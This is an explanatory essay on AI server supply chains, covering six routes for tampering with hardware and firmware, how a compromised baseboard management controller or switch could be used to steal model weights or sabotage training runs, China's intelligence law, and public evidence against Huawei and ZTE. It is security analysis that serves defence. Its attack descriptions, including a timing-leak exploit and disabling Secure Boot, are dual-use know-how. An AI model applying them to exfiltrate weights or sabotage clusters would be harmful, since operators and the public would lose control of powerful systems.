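# Bans on distrusted equipment vendors and the concentration of AI server assembly

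## How an AI server is made and where it can be tampered with

An AI server is a computer built around accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI models many times faster than an ordinary processor. Companies train or run the most capable models on frontier clusters, each made of thousands of these chips linked together in a data center. Several governments restrict computing and network equipment from makers they distrust, most often Chinese ones, because a hostile state might use the equipment to spy or cause damage. A few Taiwanese companies assemble most of the servers in frontier clusters, and they buy many of the parts from China.

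The restrictions stem from a fear of tampering, which is a deliberate, hidden change to hardware or its firmware, before or during its use. Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. The theft of model weights and the sabotage of a training run are among the gravest events that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. A less ambitious saboteur could simply stop the machines.

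### From bare board to running rack

Buyers of the largest systems now order whole racks. Nvidia presented one such rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in detail in January 2026. It holds 72 accelerators, 36 ordinary processors and 36 switch chips that connect the accelerators to one another (Chu, Patel and Nishball 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Nvidia designs the chips and most of the rack. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip foundry, makes the processors and accelerators, and other companies supply the memory.

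Separately, a circuit board factory presses copper foil and glass-fiber laminate into a stack of wiring layers, 32 of them for the board that carries the switch chips. Machines then solder chips, power converters and connectors onto this bare board. In the Rubin generation, the same stage also adds the metal plates that cooling liquid will run through.

Server assembly comes next. One Vera Rubin server, a flat "compute tray", takes two boards with two accelerators and one processor each, four network modules, a power module, a module for outside traffic and storage, a set of management modules, and a circuit board across the middle into which the others plug. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the new design, which does away with internal cables, cuts the assembly of a tray from two hours to five minutes. Chu and colleagues name only three companies able to automate this step: Foxconn,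 Quanta and Wistron. All three are contract manufacturers, companies that build servers sold or used under other companies' names. (For those that also design the servers, the trade says ODM.)

The industry numbers these stages, but not consistently. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a glossary entry by a Taiwanese server maker, defines L10 as the complete server, L11 as the filled rack and L12 as several racks working as a cluster. It defines L6 as a chassis with its motherboard and power supply but perhaps no processors yet, whereas Chu and colleagues use L6 for the soldering of boards. L10 deserves the most attention for tampering because the manufacturer may load the firmware, the drivers and an operating system image at this stage. Staff then check that the machine boots, detects every component and has the right firmware version, and they run it hot for a while to expose weak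 parts. At L11 they install switches, power and cooling, and make the firmware consistent across all the devices in the rack.

These tests are designed to find defects, so a server with a hidden extra function will pass them as long as it also does its job. There is also little time for a closer look. Martin reports in *How Dell Technologies Is Building the Engines of AI Factories* that an earlier Nvidia rack had 1.2 million parts and that Dell can build a rack, test it, ship it, test it again at the customer's site and hand it over within 24 hours. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, that organizations typically accept a delivered device without any technical check for unexpected changes.

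A rack that arrived clean may no longer be clean a year later, because operators install new firmware and technicians replace failed parts throughout the years it runs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), reports that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly.

### Six routes to compromise

MITRE (2013), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, catalogued 41 supply-chain attacks. Most follow one of the six routes below, which differ in the access an attacker needs.

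1. The vendor itself acts, willingly or under order. This attacker doesn't have to break in anywhere. The company already writes or commissions the firmware, approves the design and issues the updates, so it needs only a few cooperative employees and the ability to keep the secret from everybody else. The change can be tiny. In its description of attacks during manufacture, MITRE cites studies in which fewer than ten transistors, on a chip that may hold billions, were enough for a malicious function.

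2. An insider at a contract manufacturer makes the change. He or she needs a job on the line, in testing or in the engineering office. The station that loads firmware is probably the best place to be, since one altered file there ends up on every server that passes. Adding a chip to a board is harder, because the result has to match the customer's drawings and get past colleagues.

3. A sub-supplier delivers an altered board or component. The attacker needs access to the part's design or production, before the server maker ever sees it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) works through a case of this kind: a foundry or an outside design supplier alters an accelerator so that its arithmetic circuits age too fast. The chip passes the vendor's final tests and starts making errors later, in use. There are many candidates for this role. *Mechanisms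 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would all have to be free of suspicion before rival states could trust the same AI chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a US policy institute, points to components made in China as a lasting opening. The sub-supplier's difficulty is aim. It often can't know which customer will receive a given part, and altering every part multiplies the chances that somebody notices.

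4. Somebody intercepts the equipment in transit. This takes knowledge of the shipment, physical custody for some hours, and the skill to reseal the packaging. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for neurotechnology devices, recalls a widely reported case in which intelligence agencies did this to network equipment, and adds a cruder variant, swapping the device for a lookalike. A finished AI rack weighs more than a ton and travels to a deadline, so a spare part in a box seems the easier target.

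5. An attacker uses access during maintenance or updates. A technician alone with a server for a short time can overwrite firmware and leave no obvious trace. Someone who controls the update channel needn't visit at all, but if the device accepts only firmware that carries the right cryptographic signature, that person also needs the signing key.

6. A remote attacker exploits an accidental flaw. The attacker needs a network path to the device and knowledge of a mistake that its programmers made. This is not tampering. Nobody altered the product, and the maker may be entirely honest. It belongs on the list because the damage can be the same, and because an intruder who gets in this way may leave altered firmware behind.

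The first route and the last can be hard to tell apart, because a vendor that wanted deniable access could plant a flaw that resembles an ordinary mistake.

### What a management controller can reach

How much tampering matters depends on which part the attacker compromises. Security specialists most often discuss the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Operators can't do without it, because restarting servers by hand is impractical in a hall of several thousand.

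Anyone logged in to a management controller as an administrator, including an intruder, can cut the power, change how the machine starts, replace firmware and use a virtual screen and keyboard. NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers could use the controller to disable the checks that keep unauthorized software from starting, manipulate data on attached storage and spread further through the network. Ordinary security software runs on the operating system, a layer above the controller, so it detects little of this. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) explains that reinstalling the operating system may not help, because the intruder is operating beneath it.

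The best public demonstration concerns accidental flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack team analyzed a widely used firmware package without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. When the firmware checked a user name, it stopped at the first wrong letter, so the response time showed how many letters of a guess were right, and the team could work out a valid name. The team could then obtain a scrambled form of that user's password and guess at it offline. Another flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt without a valid password.

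The researchers then used the controller to get into the server itself. They changed its startup settings through the virtual keyboard and got a command line on the operating system without any user's credentials. Secure Boot, which blocks unauthorized startup software, was off on this machine, but they confirmed that the controller could also turn it off by writing to the chip that holds the startup firmware's settings.

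An attacker who controls the operating system could, in principle, copy weights, alter a training run or stop the server. Two defenses reduce this risk. The first is to isolate the network that connects the controllers. The internet company Cloudflare makes its management networks reachable only from inside each data center and routes administrators through guarded entry machines. This works well against outsiders on the internet but less well against a controller that arrived with altered firmware, because it is already inside the network, although it would still need a way to receive commands and send data out. The second defense is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the operating system and the data center's staff. If that protection holds, a compromised controller can no longer easily reach the weights, but it can still switch the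 server off.

### Accelerators, switches, optical modules and power units

A tampered accelerator is in theory the worst case, since it holds the model's weights and does the arithmetic. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, planted backdoors and extraction of information among the possible results. It also describes an attack on intact accelerators, in which someone with physical access taps the unencrypted connection between accelerator and server and reconstructs the whole model. Guo and Tomlinson note that many defective chips already escape factory tests and produce wrong results without warning, so an operator who finds a wrong result could mistake sabotage for an ordinary defect.

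Network switches rank close behind. During training, each accelerator calculates corrections to the model, called gradients, and the cluster combines them over the network. The network also carries updated parameters and checkpoints, which are saved copies from which a run can resume. A compromised switch could therefore read weights or falsify training data in transit, unless the endpoints encrypt and authenticate what they send. Encryption has a limit, because the switch chips in a Vera Rubin rack do some of the arithmetic themselves and can't easily add encrypted numbers.

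An attacker who can read a model's weights must still get them out of the data center, however. A large model fills hundreds of gigabytes or more, and the network that links accelerators normally has no direct connection to the internet. The attacker therefore needs an accomplice or a second compromised device to send the data out, and some high-security data centers can limit how fast data leaves.

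An optical transceiver, or optical module, is a plug-in part that converts electrical signals to light and back. Public threat analyses tend to treat network equipment as a whole, so what a compromised module could do has to be inferred from its position in the network. All the traffic of one link passes through it, which in a Vera Rubin tray can mean 800 gigabits per second. The realistic concern is that it could drop or garble that traffic. Changing the data subtly is harder, since the module would also have to recompute the checksums that the receiving end verifies. Copying model weights looks harder still, because the module carries only one link's share of the traffic, has little storage and has no obvious way to send data out except through the fiber it already serves.

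Power units handle no model data. In the current generation of racks, shared power shelves have replaced the separate supply inside each server, a design that ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, shows in the generation before Vera Rubin. A Vera Rubin rack has four shelves, with enough spare capacity to keep running if one fails. That spare capacity would not help if a hidden command shut down all four at once, and shelves from the same maker probably run the same firmware. Even one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks, but the operator can resume from the last checkpoint, so a shutdown would only cause delay. A power unit poses a greater risk if its own controller sits on the management network, where an attacker might use it to reach the servers.

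### Four facts about a product

Rules about distrusted equipment identify it by facts that people easily confuse: whose name is on the product, who owns the company that made it, where that company made it, and who can update it.

Nvidia's own racks combine work from companies in different countries. Nvidia is American, but Wistron, a Taiwanese company, builds some of the systems, and Nvidia advertises that it does so at a plant in Texas. The management chip in the Vera Rubin reference design comes from Aspeed, which is also Taiwanese. The firmware in which Nvidia's team found the 18 flaws came from American Megatrends, a US firm whose code runs in many brands of server. Large cloud companies often replace the management module with one of their own design. The chips, bare boards and finished trays in such a rack can each come from a different country, so the rack has no single place of manufacture.

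A vendor ban excludes products based on their maker's name and ownership, regardless of what an inspection would show. It addresses the first of the six routes. A location rule excludes or favors products based on where they were made, so it is more relevant to factory insiders, local suppliers and the pressure a government can put on a plant within its borders. US agencies now use both approaches. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, mentions bans on certain foreign-made equipment used in data centers. Each kind of rule can miss products the other would catch. A Chinese-owned company could satisfy a pure location rule by building in Texas, and a server full of Chinese circuit boards could pass a pure vendor ban if it were sold by an American brand.

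The power to update is the hardest of the four to determine from a label. It belongs to whoever holds the signing keys and can reach the device. That may be the brand, the firmware company, the cloud operator or a maintenance contractor, and the power can pass to someone else after the sale.

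## Intelligence laws as a reason to distrust a vendor

A government can ban a vendor without finding anything wrong with its products. The usual argument is that a state can order a company within its reach to tamper with its products during manufacture or access them after the sale, and no court will protect the company if it refuses. On this view, the products are a risk whatever the company's managers intend, even without evidence that any vendor has ever followed such an order.

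The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, made this case in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), an order that stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecom manufacturer. Huawei is a private company. Its founder holds about 1 percent of the shares and a labor union reportedly holds the rest, but the FCC noted that Huawei benefited from large state subsidies and had never allowed an independent review of this ownership structure. The FCC also pointed to opportunities to tamper with products during design and manufacture, and to maintenance contracts that give Huawei's staff authorized access to customers' networks.

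NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecom agency, supported the FCC on behalf of the executive branch (NTIA 2020). It argued that Huawei was a threat because of both the company's ties to the Chinese state and Chinese law. Both matter because the law alone is weaker evidence than people often suppose.

### Articles 7 and 14

China adopted its National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. In the FCC's translation, Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". It also requires them to keep the secrets of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require an organization or citizen "to give necessary support, assistance or cooperation", as China Justice Observer (2020) translates it. Neither article lists the forms this help can take, and neither mentions or excludes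 backdoors.

Other provisions in the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) help enforce the duty. With the required documents, officers may enter restricted premises and examine files (Article 16), and they may requisition buildings and communications equipment (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution (Article 28). The law also sets limits, at least on paper. Intelligence work must respect human rights and lawful interests (Article 8), officers must not exceed their powers (Article 19), and anyone may file a complaint if they do (Article 27).

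Much of the legal dispute is about the words "in accordance with law". Article 7 adds little if they mean that another statute must authorize each demand, but the duty is close to unlimited if they only mean that officers must follow their own procedures. The drafting history supports a broad reading of who must obey. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish brief on the law, points out that a draft of May 2017 listed types of organization, including companies, parties and state bodies. The final text has only "organizations", apparently to cover every type.

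Related laws have changed more since then. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024. In 2025 it amended its Cybersecurity Law, with higher penalties taking effect in January 2026.

### Two days to report a flaw

A 2021 Chinese rule on product security flaws gets less attention, although it applies without any secret order. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry jointly issued it that July, and it took effect on September 1 (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Its main requirement is that vendors share every vulnerability report with the industry ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

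The report must include the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The ministry's database then forwards the information to two other national centers, one of which handles internet emergencies. The law firm Garrigues explains that if the flaw is in a part the vendor bought, the vendor must also tell the part's supplier immediately. The ministry would presumably also learn of flaws in American firmware inside Chinese servers.

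Writing and testing a patch can take weeks, so Chinese officials may know of a hole that customers can't yet close. In a report summarized by the German news site B2B Cyber Security, experts at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warn that state-controlled hackers could use this interval. They suspect that some previously unknown flaws used in attacks came from the ministry's database. They infer this from the timing and the institutions involved, and nobody has publicly traced a specific attack on an AI data center to a flaw reported under the rule. Still, the rule makes a flaw more dangerous even when the vendor is honest and nobody has tampered with the product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a shorter deadline of 24 hours, but it applies to flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so the receiving agency gets much less of a head start.

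### Huawei's reply

Huawei answered with a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which it filed with the FCC in 2018 and which the Financial Times described the following year. The lawyers argued that no Chinese statute authorizes the government to order an equipment maker to plant backdoors or spyware. They said the duties of technical assistance in related security laws fall on network operators, not manufacturers, and that the intelligence law did not extend to Huawei's subsidiaries abroad. Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, accepted that organizations must assist intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local law abroad. Huawei also told the FCC that it would refuse any request for customer data and that a company could seek relief in court.

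The opinion would probably have reached the same conclusion whether or not that conclusion was true, because Chinese lawyers who openly contradict the Communist Party risk disbarment or prison. *Lawfare by proxy*, published by Sinopsis, a Czech project sharply critical of Beijing, identifies one of the opinion's two authors as a party member with an official honor for "outstanding" lawyers, though party membership doesn't make a legal argument wrong. Huawei also promoted a review by Clifford Chance, a London firm, which carried a disclaimer that nobody should take it as a legal opinion on Chinese law.

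Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, published a rebuttal in March 2019. Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reports that he had also read the Clifford Chance review and found that it generally agreed with Zhong Lun. His main objection to the opinion is that it matters little whether a statute authorizes an order to plant a backdoor if officials can give the order anyway and no court will stop them. Another specialist, Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, had submitted a statement largely supporting Huawei, according to a remark by Clarke in *Huawei* (2019), a blog post that reprints his announcement.

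In the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *Interview with Donald Clarke*, Clarke said that Chinese judges tend to see their job as minimizing social disruption and treat the wording of the law as secondary. He recalled that Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from view for several months after criticizing financial regulators, even though he could afford a lawyer. The FCC rejected Huawei's argument on similar grounds. It quoted China's chief justice, who had told courts to resist "judicial independence", and noted that Huawei's own expert on Chinese law admitted he had not considered political realities.

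Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale and runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreign critics read too much into Article 7, though he doesn't conclude that Chinese companies are safe. He thinks the text matters less than the practical power of the party-state, which could pressure a company before 2017 and could still do so if the law were repealed. Carlsson and Sinopsis agree that the statute mostly confirmed existing practice. Sinopsis also suggests that Western warnings cite it so often because pointing to a published law is easier than explaining a political system or revealing classified incidents.

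This seems right, and it means that no evidence from a company could lift the suspicion. A company could in principle show that a statute doesn't apply to it, but not that its government lacks power over it. The argument also establishes only that Beijing has an opportunity to use a vendor. Whether it would do so depends on the value of the target and the consequences of getting caught, and one exposed backdoor could ruin a vendor's exports. A frontier cluster might be valuable enough to justify the risk, but that is a judgment about motives, which Article 7 can't settle.

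US courts have largely left this judgment to the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The justices relied in part on Chinese laws that require ByteDance to assist with intelligence work. Wang and Lee (2026) trace the same argument from Huawei to TikTok, based in both cases on a prediction of what the company might have to do. Three days after the ruling, on his first day back in office, President Trump sought to delay enforcement, even though all nine justices had accepted the threat as grounds for the law (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

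### Comparable powers in the United States, Britain and Australia

Democracies also compel companies to help their intelligence services in secret. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A provider that receives a directive must give all the assistance the collection needs. In April 2024 Congress extended this duty to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. The change followed a ruling that one company, which press reports identified as a data center operator, fell outside the old definition of a provider. The new wording could well cover AI data center operators.

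In Britain, a minister can serve a telecom or internet company with a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain the ability to hand over data. This can include the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 applies most directly to hardware, because it covers companies that make or supply network components and customers' devices. It allows the attorney-general, with another minister's approval, to order a company to build a new capability. No judge approves the order in advance, although the company can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The government may not demand a "systemic weakness", a limit that critics consider vague. Disclosing information about an order without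 authorization is a crime.

Much of the case against Huawei therefore applies to American, British and Australian vendors as well. Their governments can compel them to cooperate even if they mean well, and their customers might never find out. Courts protect foreign customers less than they protect citizens, since the special court that oversees Section 702 reviews rules meant mainly to protect Americans.

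The laws differ in what happens to a company that resists. When news of a British notice to Apple leaked in early 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers and challenged the notice before a tribunal. The tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. Apple kept doing business in Britain, and nobody detained its managers. It is hard to imagine Huawei resisting Beijing in the same way. American law is also more open to correction. Congress gave the widened Section 702 a term of only two years, to April 2026, which forced another public debate, while Article 7 has no expiry date.

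These differences in the ability to refuse don't make an American product safe for every buyer. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes governments that no longer accept local data storage alone and also require local companies to run the servers, so that no foreign state has jurisdiction over them. China makes a similar case against US hardware. Whether a government should distrust a vendor depends on its relations with the vendor's home state as well as on that state's courts, and from Washington's perspective both count against Chinese vendors.

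### Factories, staff and families

If the danger comes from a state's power over people, that power can depend on where a company operates as well as who owns it. Carlsson concludes that China's intelligence law covers foreign companies' operations inside the country but not their parent companies abroad. The law probably does cover the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent. On this reading, it applies to a Taiwanese contract manufacturer's factory in Shenzhen but not to its headquarters in Taipei or its plant in Texas.

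A government can put pressure on companies outside its legal jurisdiction, as Clarke points out in his interview. Huawei made a related point to the FCC, saying that all companies operating in China, including foreign ones, must have internal party committees. The FCC replied that a company with its headquarters in China is more exposed, and gave the example of Google, which could close its Chinese search engine when it objected to censorship. A manufacturer with several large factories on the mainland can't leave so easily. In October 2023 Chinese authorities opened tax and land-use investigations at Foxconn sites while the company's founder was running for president of Taiwan. A year later Taiwan's government said that police in Zhengzhou had detained four Taiwanese employees of Foxconn. Both episodes show that Beijing has ways to put pressure on a Taiwanese company, though neither involved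 a known demand to tamper with anything.

The Chinese government may find individual employees easier to pressure than companies. Within weeks of the law's adoption, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that its open-ended duties also fell on the Chinese partners and co-workers of foreign firms. NCSC (2023), the US counterintelligence center, cautioned American companies that China's laws may compel their local Chinese staff to assist. According to Carlsson, relatives or property in China can serve as leverage even against people who live abroad and hold another citizenship. This argument could cast suspicion on anyone with family in China, which would be unjust and a poor guide to who is under pressure. It makes more sense to limit what any one employee can change alone.

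The FCC argued, citing a 2012 congressional report, that even if Huawei's leaders resisted, Chinese intelligence would need to recruit only "working-level technicians or managers". The same is true of a Taiwanese or American company's factory in mainland China, which a ban on Chinese vendors would not cover.

Ownership still affects what the recruit can achieve. An assembly worker loses access once a server ships, whereas the vendor can reach it through updates for years and can help conceal the change. A foreign owner has a strong reason to catch the culprit, and its customers can send auditors, but that safeguard is weaker in China than elsewhere. Carlsson warns that the counter-espionage and secrecy laws discourage companies from investigating their suppliers thoroughly, because they cannot be sure in advance which findings the authorities will treat as secret.

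## What governments have shown publicly against Huawei and ZTE

China's laws and party control explain how Beijing could use a vendor, but not whether it ever has. Most of the public evidence on that question concerns Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of telecom equipment. Public debate often mixes up four kinds of accusation against them: deliberate tampering, abuse of access by the vendor's staff, careless engineering, and misconduct unrelated to product security, such as evading sanctions. Tampering and abuse of access pose the greatest threat to the operator of a frontier cluster, but they are the least publicly documented.

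In October 2012, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published an influential case against Huawei and ZTE. In *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues*, its chairman and its senior Democrat, Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse telecom companies. The committee questioned the two companies about their ownership, finances and ties to the Communist Party, and counted incomplete answers against them. It did not examine particular products for flaws. The published text does not document a tampered product, but the committee put further material in a classified annex.

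Huawei dismissed the findings as rumor and speculation. ZTE replied that any company operating in China would fail the committee's test of being free from state influence. In a statement carried by the trade publication Converge Digest, it also made the self-interested but fair complaint that the committee had ignored Western vendors' Chinese manufacturing partners, which made most of the equipment then in use in the United States.

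### A malicious update in Australia

The most serious public allegation of tampering also concerns events in 2012, but it came out only in December 2021. Bloomberg reported that a major Australian carrier had installed a Huawei software update containing malicious code. The code reprogrammed the equipment to record all communications passing through it and send them to China, then deleted itself after a few days. Australian intelligence concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the team of Huawei technicians who maintained the network.

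Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed that Australian or US agencies had briefed them on the breach, and seven described the evidence in detail. Six said that US agencies had confirmed a similar attack through Huawei equipment in the United States that year, but gave no details.

The many witnesses mostly repeat what the same agencies told them, so their agreement is good evidence that the agencies believed the story but weaker evidence that it was true. Nobody has published the code. Investigators traced suspicious traffic to Huawei equipment but arrived too late to find more than fragments, so they reconstructed the attack with the help of informants and intercepted conversations. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, confirmed both the intrusion and the tampered update under her own name. Mike Rogers, who had led the House investigation, declined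 to discuss the incident but said that governments had privately shown world leaders evidence of tampered updates.

Two former insiders identified the carrier as Optus, which said it knew nothing of the alleged incident. TPG, the successor to Huawei's other large Australian customer, said there had been no such malware in its network. Huawei, in its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report*, asked why the story relied on politicians and former officials instead of independent technical experts. It said that its equipment would refuse an altered update and that its service engineers could not access or compile source code. If those protections already worked in 2012, attackers with a corrupt technician would still have needed a way around the check on updates, or help from somebody inside Huawei who could approve an altered one.

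Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior leaders knew of the attack. Whether they knew matters for judging the company, but it makes little difference to a customer whose data has gone to China.

### The African Union's nightly data transfers

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. The Chinese government had paid for the $200 million building, and Huawei had supplied most of its computer systems. An African Union computer scientist noticed the traffic in January 2017. The organization then bought new servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them. A search of the building uncovered microphones in desks and walls.

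*What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019), an analysis by the US think tank New America, shows that little of the evidence about the hack relates to Huawei's products. Le Monde reported backdoors but relied on unnamed internal sources and didn't explain how the data got out. The Financial Times confirmed the hack within days but didn't explain how it worked either. Charles Clancy, a former NSA researcher, told Congress that the Chinese military could have installed hacking tools without the vendor's knowledge or help. China's ambassador called the report "ridiculous and preposterous", and the African Union's chairman denied knowing of any spying.

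Huawei told the BBC that any leak did not come from its technology, because the data center facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions. That is hard to reconcile with what Huawei had advertised on its own website, that its system placed all the African Union's computing and storage in the central data center. The discrepancy damages Huawei's credibility but doesn't show how the data left. Since China had paid for the whole building, its spies had many ways to get in, so the case is better evidence that China spied on the African Union than that anyone tampered with a Huawei product.

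### Access without proof of abuse

Other reports concern what a vendor's staff could access while running a network. In April 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant described a confidential 2010 report by the consultancy Capgemini for KPN, the largest Dutch carrier. The consultants found that Huawei personnel, including some in China, could listen to calls on KPN's mobile network and see which numbers the Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping. Unlike the Australian story, this one is based on a document written for the customer before Huawei became a diplomatic issue. But the document showed only that Huawei's staff had access, and KPN said it had never found that Huawei had taken customer data. Huawei denied any wrongdoing.

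US officials made a broader claim to the Wall Street Journal in February 2020. They said that for more than a decade Huawei had secretly been able to access networks, without carriers' permission, through the interfaces that police and intelligence agencies use to intercept communications. Most governments require telecom equipment to include such an interface. Meyer (2020) explained in Fortune that the equipment maker isn't supposed to use it unless the carrier agrees. According to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*, a summary of the Journal's story, the US government kept the intelligence highly classified until late 2019 and then gave details to allies including Britain and Germany.

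Robert O'Brien, then the US national security adviser, said on the record that the United States had evidence that Huawei could covertly access telecom networks. The Register (2020) reported that officials would not say whether they had seen Huawei do so. Huawei replied that it had never covertly accessed a telecom network, "nor do we have the capability to do so" (Android Authority, 2020).

An unnamed Huawei official was less categorical, telling the Journal that access without the carrier's permission was "extremely implausible and would be discovered immediately". Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, took this as an admission, because access must be possible for anyone to discover it. One loosely worded sentence is weak evidence for that conclusion. A careful engineer at Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's European competitors, might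 say the same about equipment that their own company maintains. Proof that Huawei kept access that other vendors give up would set it apart, but the US government has not published any.

CNN reported in July 2022 that an FBI investigation had concluded Huawei equipment on cell towers near military bases in the rural Midwest could also capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those of the command that controls US nuclear weapons. CNN's sources did not establish that anyone had intercepted any communications. Huawei said its equipment worked only on commercial frequencies and couldn't reach the military's. Engineers could test that claim by examining the radios, but the FBI released no technical findings. The towers' location is still a reasonable concern, because equipment that is harmless elsewhere can be dangerous next to a missile base.

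The clearest allegation that Huawei's staff misused their access is a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that its technicians had, in at least two instances, helped African governments spy on political opponents by intercepting encrypted messages and tracking phones. Huawei also denied this. The allegation doesn't involve Chinese espionage. If the report is right, the case shows more about what skilled staff with network access can do than about orders from Beijing.

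### Vodafone's telnet dispute

The best-documented flaws could have innocent explanations. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported on internal security documents from the carrier Vodafone. A presentation from October 2009 listed 26 open bugs, six of them critical, in the home internet routers that Huawei supplied to Vodafone Italy. Vodafone asked Huawei to remove or block telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device remotely, because it could give Huawei access to sensitive data.

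Vodafone's Italian unit investigated again in early 2011. It found the telnet service, demanded its removal and was assured that Huawei had fixed the problem. Further tests showed that the service could still be started. Huawei then refused to remove it entirely, saying that it needed telnet to configure and test the routers during manufacture, but offered to switch it off afterwards. Vodafone's security chief wrote that he was most worried that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried to hide it, and then refused to remove it.

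In public the two companies played this down. Vodafone said it had found no unauthorized access, that Huawei had fixed the faults at the time, and that the service "would not have been accessible from the internet", according to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*. Huawei called the service a maintenance function common across the industry. Bloomberg's sources disputed the timeline and said flaws had persisted beyond 2012 and in four other countries. Vodafone had reasons to play the faults down, since it was still buying from Huawei and opposed a ban.

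Stefano Zanero, a computer security professor in Milan, told Bloomberg that these flaws were typical of backdoors because they were deniable, gave access and tended to return in later versions. But a badly managed software company also reintroduces old faults, and factory technicians do use such services. The documents support a charge of poor engineering and evasive dealing with a customer, but they can't establish intent. British officials also found several hundred flaws and issues in Huawei equipment in 2018. Flaws alone don't set a Chinese vendor apart, though, since Nvidia's team found 18 in American management-controller firmware.

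### The verdict of November 2026

Only one set of accusations against Huawei has gone through a full criminal trial. On November 24, 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, money laundering and stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted it of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, according to Sisak and Neumeister's *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

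The US Department of Justice brought 16 counts against Huawei in 2020 but narrowed the case before trial. In April 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that *Huawei racketeering trial delayed to September after US unseals trimmed-down case* (Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "trimmed-down". The alleged thefts were commercial. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from its US competitor Cisco, and that one of its workers had taken a robotic arm from a competitor's lab to photograph and measure it. The defense blamed a few employees out of more than 200,000 and said that Huawei had recalled the Cisco-derived routers.

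At Huawei's racketeering conspiracy trial in New York, the first prosecution witness, a US citizen who had worked for an internet company in Iran, described a meeting at which Huawei pitched a way to analyze Iranians' behavior online (Neumeister 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*). That would be selling a surveillance product to a repressive state, but prosecutors did not charge Huawei with planting a backdoor in anyone's network.

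ZTE has a similar record. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping US technology to Iran and obstructing the investigation. A year later the Commerce Department cut it off from American suppliers for several months because ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible.

These convictions are a good reason to trust the companies' denials less. But they are weak evidence that either company would tamper with a product for Beijing, since tampering would benefit it much less commercially than stealing a competitor's design. A criminal record alone also doesn't distinguish Chinese vendors from the alternatives. Ericsson, which has replaced Huawei in many Western networks, agreed in 2019 to pay more than $1 billion to settle US bribery charges.

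### The reasons allies gave

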